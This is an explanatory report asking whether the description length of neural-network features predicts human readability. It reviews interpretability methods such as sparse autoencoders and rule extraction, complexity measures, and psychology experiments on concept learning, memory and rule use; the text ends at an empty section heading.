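# Does description length predict which learned neural network features people can read as rules?

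## What do feature, rule and description length mean here?

A neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are right, and no programmer writes down what the network should look for. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. Some of the patterns they find are easy to put into words, such as "active on the word *blue*". For others, a person can look at a hundred examples and agree that they belong together, but still be unable to state a test for the next one, much as most people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how. A natural guess is that patterns with a short description can be read as rules, and patterns whose shortest description is very long cannot. Testing that guess takes care because "feature", "rule" and "length" each have several meanings.

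### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A language model computes separate activations for each word or piece of a word, and those from one layer form a list of *d* numbers, which we can picture as a point in *d*-dimensional space.

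In the simplest case, one neuron stands for one thing. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron whose activation is large on "blue" and near zero elsewhere. Changing its value by hand shifts the model towards or away from blue-related output. Many neurons instead respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a layer encodes more properties than it has neurons, so each property gets a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) and the directions overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for every property.

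Researchers look for meaning in directions as well as in neurons, so the word "feature" now has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: single neurons, directions, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and components of a circuit, which is a part of the network that carries out some behaviour. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, read off from one neuron or one direction in its activations, whether or not anyone can describe it. Barez and colleagues use the word for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, but that definition would assume part of the answer to this report's question by excluding properties nobody can describe.

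There are infinitely many directions to choose from, and the usual tool for proposing candidates is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An ordinary autoencoder squeezes data through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. In a sparse autoencoder, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, the middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, and a penalty on using many entries at once takes the place of the bottleneck. A researcher first runs a large body of text through the network and records the activations *h* at one place. An encoder turns each *h* into a longer list *z* that consists mostly of zeros. A decoder then multiplies each entry of *z* by a direction of its own and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt version *ĥ*. Training minimises, on average over the text,

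‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared rebuilding error, the right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, and λ sets how heavily that sum weighs. Counting the non-zero entries would be closer to the aim, but a count changes in jumps and gives the training procedure no slope to follow. Some later versions simply keep the *k* largest entries and set the rest to zero. Either way, each direction in the decoder's dictionary is a proposed feature.

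The dictionary lists directions without naming them. A person or another program has to collect the inputs on which a direction is most active and guess what they have in common. The formula above favours describing each activation with few entries, but it doesn't refer to words or rules, so an entry that helps shorten those descriptions may take pages to describe.

It isn't settled whether finding features requires an SAE. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in one type of layer (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) are as sparse a set of features as the entries of an SAE. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of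 a neuron's activation. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

### The forms a rule can take

A rule is an explicit statement of when a feature is active, or of what a network outputs. An activation is a number, so writing a rule first requires choosing a threshold above which the feature counts as active. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) chose the threshold that gave the most information about the network's final output. They then split each of the neuron's inputs at the value most informative about the neuron, turning it into a yes-or-no condition. Logicians call such a condition, or its negation, a literal.

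The simplest rule is a conjunction, such as "A and B and not C". A single conjunction usually describes a neuron badly, because many different input patterns can activate the neuron. A rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of several conjunctions, called terms, and is true when at least one term is true. Any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs can be written in DNF. In the worst case, the rule lists every input pattern for which the answer is yes, which makes it a lookup table written in logical notation.

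"At least M of N" rules are more compact. "At least two of X₁, X₂ and not-X₃" stands for (X₁ and X₂) or (X₂ and not-X₃) or (X₁ and not-X₃). The rule is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M equals 1. Odense and d'Avila Garcez favour this form because it resembles a neuron. A neuron with weights of 1 and a threshold of M computes exactly such a rule. A rule can also be a short program, with arithmetic, loops and intermediate results.

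### How to measure length

The length of a description is the number of bits or symbols it takes in some description language, meaning a set of basic operations and concepts. The most general choice is a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. A random sequence with four times as many 0s as 1s can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits and no further. It has a statistical regularity, but most of its length is detail that no rule captures.

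No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input. If one could, a slightly longer program could run through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose complexity was far greater than the program's own length, and print it. That program would be a short description of a string that has no short description, which is a contradiction. In practice, finding a short program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most that program's length, but failing to find one shows very little.

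Description length also depends on the choice of language, though within limits. By the invariance theorem, the shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. This is because adding an interpreter for language B, written in language A, to the front of any B program makes an A program. The constant is about the length of the interpreter, and it stops mattering for very long data. Grünwald warns that the theorem is of little help for small data, where the result may depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

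The minimum description length (MDL) principle is the workable relative of this idea. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, calls it a practical variant of Kolmogorov complexity, because it replaces the universal programming language with a more restricted one. In its simplest form, the two-part code, one prefers the model that minimises

L(model) + L(data given model)

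where the left-hand part is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the right-hand part is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. That mostly means writing down the model's errors. Take points scattered around a gentle curve. A straight line is short to state and leaves large errors. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves none, but all its coefficients have to go into the description. The sum is smallest somewhere in between.

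For a feature, the model can be a rule and the data a record of when the feature was active. Given the rule, a list of its exceptions is enough to reconstruct the record. If the record covers 1,024 inputs, identifying ten exceptions takes about 78 bits, so a rule with ten mistakes gives a shorter total description than a perfect rule only if the rule itself is more than about 78 bits shorter.

L(model) is the weak spot because it depends on the choice of code. Grünwald notes that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which threatens to make the whole procedure arbitrary. Galbrun points out that people who design such codes by hand can be accused of "putting your fingers on the scale".

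### One function, several lengths

An example with ten inputs, each either on or off, shows how large the effect can be. The inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. One function of these inputs is true when at least 5 are on. Another, called parity, is true when an odd number are on.

Written as an OR of ANDs, "at least 5 of 10" needs one term for every way of choosing five inputs out of ten, which makes 252 terms of 5 literals, or 1,260 literals in all. No shorter OR of ANDs expresses the same rule. If a pattern has exactly five inputs on, a term that is true of it but leaves out one of the five would stay true when that input went off and only four were on. So each of the 252 patterns needs its own term naming all five inputs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez measure the length of a rule by this count, and on their measure no "at least M of N" rule over ten inputs is longer. "At least 1 of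 10" and "all 10" take ten literals each.

Parity needs an even longer description because every term must mention all ten inputs. Changing any single input changes the answer, so a term that left one out would stay true when that input changed and would be wrong in one of the two cases. Each term therefore matches exactly one pattern. Half of the 1,024 patterns have an odd number of inputs on, so parity needs 512 terms of 10 literals each. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives the same argument for ANDs of ORs, and Wesonga (2026), in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, uses the fact about terms in a computer-checked proof.

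In a programming language with addition, the same two functions can be written as `sum(x) >= 5` and `sum(x) % 2 == 1`, where `% 2` gives the remainder after division by two. Each is about ten characters long, or under 100 bits.

Addition doesn't help describe an arbitrary function of ten binary inputs. Listing the function's answers in a fixed order takes 1,024 bits, and there is seldom a much shorter description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions and fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so in any given language fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list.

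| Function of ten inputs | As an OR of ANDs | In a language with addition |
|---|---|---|
| All ten on | 1 term, 10 literals | one line |
| At least five on | 252 terms, 1,260 literals | one line |
| An odd number on | 512 terms, 5,120 literals | one line |
| An arbitrary function | up to 512 terms | nearly always about 1,024 bits |

Each literal takes about 4.3 bits because there are twenty to choose from. Writing "at least 5 of 10" as an OR of ANDs therefore takes about 5,400 bits, five times as many as the table of answers. Someone who measured length only in this language would have to conclude that the function has no real rule.

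Nesting, like addition, can shorten a description. Wesonga proves that a parity circuit with any fixed number of layers of ANDs and ORs must grow in size faster than any power of the number of inputs, whereas a formula whose depth can grow with the logarithm of that number stays at polynomial size. Neurons are another description language. A single neuron can compute "at least 5 of 10" but not parity. Ten neurons with thresholds from 1 to 10, plus an eleventh that adds their outputs with alternating signs, can compute the parity of ten inputs.

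The invariance theorem does not make the measurement independent of the choice of language. It applies only to general-purpose languages, and the OR of ANDs is not one. Even between two general-purpose languages, the constant by which description lengths may differ can easily exceed the 1,024 bits at issue here.

The same thing happens with real features. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata thinks that both images contain a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and to fox faces. On this reading, the neuron can be described with one term if the language includes contours, but a language of objects needs a list joined by OR that gets longer with every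 new example. Nanda still regards several of Cammarata's examples as polysemantic, and part of such a disagreement is about which concepts a description may use.

### Three questions and a circle

Description length can mean the length of the shortest solution to a task, of what a network learned, or of the explanation a person reads. These are different quantities and raise different questions.

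Does a task with a short solution lead to a readable network? Parity has a one-line solution, but nothing in the training data contains that line. A network that gives the right answer on all 1,024 patterns might do so with eleven counting neurons or with the equivalent of a lookup table, and its answers alone would not reveal which. (Whether training finds parity at all is a separate matter.)

A network or a single feature with a short minimal description may not read as a rule, because a reader would still have to find that description and understand the operations in it. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, yet the digits look like noise to anyone who does not know where they come from. In *Simplicity*, Chater and Vitányi propose that the human mind prefers the patterns with the shortest descriptions. They note that this is difficult to test because predictions depend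 on assumptions about mental representation, and because people may fail to find a simple pattern that is there. Both difficulties also arise when people try to understand a network.

One can test whether people find short rules readable by giving them rules of different lengths and seeing which ones they can learn and apply. This doesn't require a neural network, but "readable" still has to be defined. For example, anyone can check whether an odd number of ten lamps are lit by counting them, but that is not the same as seeing it at a glance.

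Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, people might find every short rule easy to read, but a network trained on a simple task might still contain no short rules.

How researchers measure length can also decide the answer in advance. If they define a feature's length as the length of the best rule anyone has found for it, then "short features are readable" is nearly true by definition, because a feature counts as short only once someone has found a short rule for it. A feature with no known rule counts as long, even if it has a short rule that the search missed.

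Odense and d'Avila Garcez want to measure comprehensibility, but they note that it is partly subjective and use the length of the rule instead. For one neuron in an image classifier, their search returned an "at least 5 of 13" rule. With a mild penalty on length it returned "at least 3 of 4", and with a heavy penalty it returned a single condition. These rules contain 6,435, 12 and 1 literals, and the error rises about fivefold from the longest to the shortest. The search is a heuristic that can miss the best rule when the inputs are correlated. Their method is a reasonable way to chart the trade-off between length and accuracy, which was their purpose, but it cannot test whether length predicts readability because it uses length as the measure of readability.

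Testing whether description length predicts readability requires a measure of length that can be computed before anyone has written the rule. One candidate is the prequential code, which Galbrun describes among the alternatives to the two-part code. A predictor goes through the data one item at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. For each item, the code adds −log₂ of the probability assigned to the right answer, and the predictor updates before moving on. The total is a length in bits, and computing it doesn't require writing down a model. For a feature, the items would be inputs and the answers "active" or "not active". If the total were well below the code length obtained by guessing from the feature's overall frequency, the feature would have a regularity, and one could then test separately whether people can state it.

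The choice of predictor still matters, for the same reason that the choice of language does. On parity, a predictor that can count and take remainders soon adds almost nothing to the total. One that relies on similarity to stored examples does worse than a coin toss, because the patterns most similar to a given one differ from it in a single input and so have the opposite answer.

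## Are shorter descriptions easier for people to learn, remember and use?

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to learn six kinds of category, and parity was the hardest. Psychologists still disagree about why, and much of the disagreement is about whether the length of the shortest description explains it. Memory researchers later took up the same idea. Computer scientists mostly assumed that short rules are readable, and only a few tested this.

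### Learning a category from examples

Eight objects can cover every combination of black or white, square or round, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of them as the members of a category. Swaps such as colour with shape, or black with white, don't change a category's logic, so the 70 categories fall into only six types.

*The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, 2013) describes how Shepard's team tested the six types of concept. In the first study, people saw one object at a time, guessed whether it belonged to the category, and gradually learned the category. In two later studies, they saw all eight objects already sorted, and had to remember the category and formulate a rule for it. The order of difficulty hardly changed between studies. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V at about the same level, and finally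 type VI. Other researchers have replicated this result many times.

In the table, *a*, *b* and *c* are the three features, each on or off. A prime means NOT, adjacent letters mean AND, and a plus sign means OR.

| Type | Which objects belong | Formula | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | *a* is off | a′ | 1 |
| II | *a* and *b* match | ab + a′b′ | 4 |
| III | *b* is off if *c* is on, *a* is off if *c* is off | a′(bc)′ + ab′c | 6 |
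| IV | at most one feature is on | a′(bc)′ + ab′c′ | 6 |
| V | *a* is on exactly when *b* and *c* both are | a′(bc)′ + abc | 6 |
| VI | an even number of features are on | a(b′c + bc′) + a′(bc + b′c′) | 10 |

The formulas come from *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), in which Feldman searched for the shortest way to write each type with AND, OR, NOT and brackets. Uncompressed, every type is an OR of four ANDs with three literals each, for a total of 12 literals. The compressed lengths rise in the same order as the difficulty, with the same three-way tie in the middle.

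Six types are too few for a good test, so Feldman ran a larger one. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Feldman used all 41 types of category with three or four features and two to four members. Participants saw the members in the top half of a screen and all the other objects below. They had five seconds for each object in the smaller group, then sorted every object from memory. For most types, Feldman also ran a version with the labels swapped, so that the larger group became the category. Swapping the labels doesn't change the length of the formula, since it only puts a NOT in front.

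Accuracy fell steadily as the formulas got longer, and people did better when the smaller group was labelled as the category. Together, length and labelling explained half of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.50). Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20 percentage points of that to labelling, which leaves about 30 for length. Within single families of types, where the number of features and members is fixed, length alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variation.

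The labelling effect also explains why earlier psychologists found that people learn "*a* and *b*" more easily than "*a* or *b*", although the two formulas are equally long. Feldman points out that both formulas split four objects into a group of one and a group of three. The category is the single object with AND and the group of three with OR.

Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a procedure based on a standard minimisation method to find shorter formulas than Feldman's. With the new lengths, the six types were no longer in the correct order of difficulty. Type III, for example, can be written as a′c′ + b′c, with four literals instead of six. That makes it as short as type II, although people find it harder.

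The choice of operators is a more serious problem for the theory. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird see no good reason to stop at AND, OR and NOT, and ask why people shouldn't also have "or else", the exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two things is. With that operator, the description of type VI, the hardest category to learn, shrinks from ten literals to three, while type III, a category of middling difficulty, still needs four. One can rescue the theory by supposing that people lack the operator, but that means using the difficulty data to choose the language, so the same data can't also test the theory.

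Some rival theories do without formulas altogether. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) proposed to measure how well a category survives small changes. Flip one feature in every member and note what share of the members still belong. For type I the three shares are 0, 1 and 1, since only *a* matters. For type VI they are all 0, because any single flip turns even into odd. Treat the three shares as coordinates and let *d* be their distance from zero. The complexity of a category with *n* members is then

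n / (1 + d)

which gives 4 for type VI and about 1.66 for type I.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer to count mental models, the separate possibilities that a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. If a disease always involves fever and a rash, with or without a headache, the headache is irrelevant and one model is enough. For the six types, the number of models equals the number of terms in the shortest OR of ANDs, so it is also a description length, in a more restricted language than Feldman's.

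| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's formulas, in literals | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Corrected formulas, in literals | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vigo's complexity | 1.66 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 4.00 |

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that mental models explain 57% of the variation in difficulty on Feldman's larger data set, and that Vigo's measure explains about 42%. A later measure of Feldman's, which breaks a concept into simpler parts, explains about 50%. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird are arguing for their own theory, but they concede that Feldman's later measure captures something the models miss. All these measures predict that type I is the easiest and type VI the hardest, so we can't use the well-known ordering of the types to choose between them. The ordering also isn't evidence that people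 compress anything, because type VI is parity, which would also be hard for someone who only compares new objects with remembered ones.

Some experimenters asked people to describe the rules they had learned, which gives more direct evidence about which language people use. In work that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report, people worked out how the positions of three switches controlled a light, then described the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were minimal formulas. Most were lists of alternatives joined by "or". Many used words that no Boolean formula has, such as "in the same position", or added up the switches turned to the right. One participant explained that the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off". The shortest formulas for this rule have six literals, and the concept is difficult according to every theory in the table, but it was easy with the word "all".

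This supports the general idea more than it supports Feldman's measure. People seem to look for compact descriptions, but in ordinary language, which has "same", "all" and numbers. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) also moved away from Boolean formulas. They used the MDL principle to predict how well people learn regular and irregular categories in two dimensions, and reported a good fit.

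These experiments also differ from reading an explanation of a neural network, because participants had to discover the category themselves, often within seconds, while a reader is given the rule. Someone who is told that type VI means "an even number of features are on" can probably sort all eight objects immediately, however long it would have taken to work out the rule from examples.

### Remembering sequences

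Memory experiments come closer to testing description length properly, because one group of researchers defined a language for one task and then tested it on another.

In the first task, Amalric, Wang and colleagues (*The language of geometry*, 2017) flashed a dot at one corner of an octagon after another and asked people to click where it would go next. They described the dot's route in a language with instructions for moving one or two corners round, reflecting across an axis, jumping to the opposite corner, and repeating something *n* times, with a shifted starting point if necessary. Each basic instruction adds a fixed amount to the description's length, and a repetition adds an amount that grows with the logarithm of *n*. Going round the octagon corner by corner has a description length of 5. Drawing a square and then a second square one corner further on has a length of 8, and drawing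 two rectangles has a length of 10. Of the 5,040 routes that start at a given corner and visit each corner once, 768 have no regularity that the language can use to shorten the description, and their length is 16.

Participants saw the first two positions and had to guess the third, then the fourth, and so on. After a mistake, the sequence restarted with the mistake corrected. The researchers tested French adults, five-year-olds, and teenagers and adults of the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with limited access to schooling and few words for geometry. All the groups picked up on rotations and symmetries without instruction, and the pattern of errors fitted the theory that people store the shortest description. The Munduruku's limited schooling makes it unlikely that the language is just a summary of school geometry.

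*A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) replaces the octagon's positions with two tones, a high and a low one, labelled A and B. The only instructions left are "stay", "change" and "repeat". Repetitions can contain other repetitions, so a long sequence can have a short description. For example, AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB have the same description length. Among sequences of 16 tones, the description length is 6 for both strict alternation and eight As followed by eight Bs, and 23 for the most irregular sequence in the study.

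In an experiment by Planton and colleagues, listeners heard one tone sequence repeatedly and then had to react when a tone was wrong. The researchers combined speed and errors into one score in milliseconds, with higher scores meaning worse performance. For ten sequences of 16 tones, the score rose almost in a straight line with description length (r = 0.98), and listeners' own ratings of complexity tracked description length nearly as closely (r = 0.94). The four sequences with the shortest descriptions, built from runs of one, two, four or eight identical tones, were about equally easy, as expected from the description language. Listeners caught only 41% of the wrong tones in the most complex sequence.

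The effect was weaker for shorter sequences. Each extra unit of description length slowed listeners by about 52 milliseconds for sequences of 16 tones, 24 for 12 tones, 11 for 8 tones and 1 for 6 tones. These estimates control for how surprising the wrong tone was, given which tones usually followed each other. The 6-tone estimate is indistinguishable from zero and excludes the sequence AAAAAA, which hardly needs memorising. Planton and colleagues think people can remember six tones without compressing them. A fifth experiment found a similar effect when people heard or saw eight-item sequences, and it was stronger for the ones they saw.

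Planton and colleagues then compared their measure with six others on the pooled results for sounds. Some count runs of identical tones, symmetrical stretches or the changes within every part of a sequence. One is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pairs of neighbouring tones are. Another is Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a common file-compression method, and the last is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity based on very small computing machines. That estimate rises so steeply with length that it rates every twelve-tone sequence as far more complex than every six-tone one, whereas people found AAAAAABBBBBB slightly easier than ABAAAB. Lempel–Ziv did badly because it cannot describe a repetition of a repetition. Only the measure based on changes came close to theirs in a plain correlation (0.81 against 0.82), and it did clearly worse once the analysis allowed for differences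 between listeners.

A modified version of the new measure, which keeps runs of identical tones whole, predicted performance best. For example, the shortest description of ABBAAB has length 5, but it divides the sequence into AB, BA and AB, which splits both pairs of identical tones. If runs have to stay whole, the length is 9. The better predictions from this restricted length suggest that people group identical tones first and only then look for a pattern, so they may never consider the shortest description. Even in this very favourable case, the best predictor was the length of a description that people are likely to find.

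One reason for caution is that Planton and colleagues chose the longer sequences with their own language in mind. Their measures also performed best on shorter sequences, though, and there they tested every six-tone pattern and every eight-tone pattern with equal numbers of As and Bs. Another reason is that in the twelve-tone experiment, entropy and the number of symmetries matched people's ratings of complexity better than description length did. The researchers also say they did not design the experiments to test the measures against each other.

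The approach also extends to drawings. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2022) proposed a small language for drawing geometric shapes, and found that the length of the shortest program for a shape predicted how hard people found the shape to encode. Geometric shapes are quite different from features in a language model, but the result suggests that description length predicts memory well when the description language contains the operations people use and there is too much material to store item by item.

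### Applying a set of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested how people work through a written explanation, which is different from remembering a pattern. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. The rules described imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Half of the experiments were about which food an alien would like, and half were about which drug would treat its symptoms. People had to predict the recommendation, check a given one, or say whether it would still hold if one fact about the alien changed.

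The researchers varied three things separately. First, they varied size, using 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion. Second, they varied the number of intermediate concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. A chunk is a combination of conditions that can recur in several rules, and the researchers either wrote it out in place or gave it a name and its own line. Third, they varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who can handle simple logic.

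| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, drugs | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Concepts written out in place, not named | −13.0 | −7.9 |

The effects of intermediate concepts were clear in both domains. The effect of size passed the researchers' strict significance test in only one, and the effect of repetitions could be chance. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up as extra time. The type of question mattered a lot, however. When size varied, questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

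The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that shorter descriptions are easier to use. Naming a recurring combination of conditions and reusing the name can shorten a long description, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named version. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the extra lines made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. They leave open whether names would help if they were familiar or came up more often.

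Familiarity seems likely to be part of the answer. The researchers mention the old demonstration that CIAFBINSA is easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, which works because the reader already knows the three agencies. A reader has to look up a newly invented name, and each look-up takes time. If familiarity does matter, a reader's description language grows slowly, and a term that shortens a description can still take effort to understand.

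Lage and colleagues wrote one decision set by hand for each combination of settings, so a quirk of a single set could look like an effect of its size, which makes the exact numbers less reliable. The large difference between the effects of intermediate concepts and extra lines is probably not due to such quirks, since it appeared in both domains, but this evidence is weaker because the rule sets had the same logical structure in both.

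### Believing a rule

A reader may be able to apply a rule well and still not believe it. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) used learning algorithms to produce pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. They asked online workers which rule in each pair was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule used only smell to classify a mushroom as edible, while the long rule used broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and a brown spore print. Other pairs were about traffic deaths by country, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings.

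Overall, the workers showed no preference for the shorter rules. In the paper's 2018 preprint, the researchers report the rank correlation between length and plausibility, where zero means no relation and a positive number means that people favoured the longer rule. It was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, but too close to zero to be meaningful for traffic (0.05) and films (−0.01). The results come from 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs, only ten of which were about mushrooms, so the strongest correlation is based on few rules.

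Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some workers had misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both, and someone who reads a rule that way will think that each added condition makes it cover more. So they repeated the experiment with extra test questions that required noticing that two conditions excluded each other. The preference for long rules disappeared for cities and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms, where it stayed significant. The new questions also screened out far more people (44% failed the mushroom quiz, up from 13%), so part of the change may come from a different group of workers.

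Results from earlier studies were mixed. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students chose the larger models for employment data, a subject they knew something about, and the smaller ones for contact lens data. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected automatically learned rules for being too short.

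An example from the paper shows why the doctors' complaint makes sense. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is excellent for picking elephants out of a zoo, but it leaves out that elephants are heavy and grey, with tusks and big ears. Someone who wants to know what an elephant is needs a longer description. Similarly, the shortest rule that predicts when a network feature is active might use one convenient clue and leave out most of what the active inputs have in common.

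### What "readable" can mean

"Readable" has at least three senses, and length affects each one differently. A rule is simulable if a person can apply it to a new case by hand, correctly and in reasonable time. Lage and colleagues measured this, and Fürnkranz and colleagues define "comprehensible" in nearly the same way, by how few mistakes a person makes on new cases. A rule is memorable if a person can learn the pattern and remember it well enough to notice when something breaks it. A rule is plausible if people are inclined to accept it.

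A rule that is easy to remember can still be implausible or hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues imagine a model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. This rule is easy to remember and apply, but nobody should believe it. They also cite a Randall Munroe joke in which a driver is told to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. These directions are short and easy to memorise, but following them means testing numbers for primality at every junction. A count of symbols leaves out the work needed to apply them, just as a program's length is a poor guide to how long it runs.

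Simulability is the first of the three to test for a feature inside a neural network. A person reads the proposed rule and predicts whether the feature will be active on inputs they haven't seen, and researchers compare those predictions with the network's activations. Memorability matters mostly to someone who has to keep many features in mind at once. Plausibility is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to ask people what they think, but it's a poor guide to whether the rule is right. The workers who preferred the longer mushroom rules couldn't check them, and someone who reads a convincing description of a feature is in much the same position until they test it.

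## What decides whether a pattern is handled by a rule or recognised as a whole?

Someone sorting mushrooms can use a rule, checking the gills, stalk and spore print against a list, or recognise a mushroom holistically, by its overall likeness to ones that were safe before. Feldman's formula length predicts fairly well how hard a category is to learn, but not which of these two methods a learner will use. Psychologists have proposed other deciding factors, such as the number of exceptions, whether people can attend to the relevant properties one at a time, and how often the same item recurs, but only some of these relate to description length.

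### Rules with remembered exceptions

Early research on concepts assumed that people learn simple rules. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) recount in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces* that this view lost ground when Eleanor Rosch and others argued that most everyday categories have no tidy definition and that some members are more typical than others. Exemplar models did much better. In these models, people store the examples they have met and put a new object in the category whose examples it most resembles.

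The RULEX model, short for "rule plus exception", revived rule-based explanations of how people learn categories that no simple rule fits perfectly. *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) proposed that people form a simple rule and memorise the occasional exception. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993) describes the steps a simulated learner follows. The learner picks one property, usually a conspicuous one, and tries it as a rule. If no single property works perfectly, the learner settles for one that is right often enough. If none is, it tries properties joined by "and". When an object breaks the rule, the learner may store some of the object's properties as an exception. To classify something new, the learner checks the exceptions first and uses the rule only if none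 applies. Most steps are partly random, so different learners end up with different rules.

Palmeri and Nosofsky tested this on 227 students, who learned whether drawings of rockets came from planet A or planet B. The rockets had two forms each of wing, nose, porthole and tail, and no simple rule separated the five A rockets from the four B rockets. A student could use the rule "wing 1 means planet A and wing 2 means planet B", which is right for seven of the nine. Two exceptions cover the others: wing 2 with porthole 1 and tail 1 means A, and wing 1 with porthole 2 and tail 2 means B. A student who knows the rule and both exceptions gets all nine right without remembering any whole rocket.

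The students then classified seven new rockets without feedback. Of the 128 possible sets of answers, the better half of the learners gave only 31, and three were common. Two of the three are the answers a student would give by using one property as a rule. The third is the set a student would give by judging how similar each new rocket was to the training rockets. Afterwards, some students reported simple rules and others said they had memorised the rockets. RULEX reproduced the two rule-like sets of answers but badly underestimated the third, while an exemplar model called ALCOVE did the reverse. Yet both models explained about 99% of the variation in the average answers, so the averages alone would have hidden the difference between students who used rules and students who judged by similarity.

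The rockets and the shortest description of their categories were the same for every student, so a difference in description length can't explain why some students used a rule and others went by similarity.

One objection is that the rule-like answers may not come from rules. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that exemplar models also account very well for data that look like rule use, including the six types of category that Shepard and colleagues tested, because the models let attention vary across features. If nearly all the attention goes to the wings, judging that a rocket looks like the A rockets is much the same as judging that it has wing 1.

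To test whether people are using a rule or likeness to known examples, researchers need a new item that the two would classify differently. Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008) describe such experiments in *Rule-based extrapolation*. People who had learned a rule with exceptions saw a new item that most resembled one of the exceptions. Someone judging by likeness should treat it as another exception, but people followed the rule. Nosofsky and Palmeri add that people later recognise the exceptions better than other items, as expected if they had made a special effort to store them. But Nosofsky and Palmeri don't think RULEX is enough by itself, and want to combine it with a memory for examples.

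### How many exceptions a rule can bear

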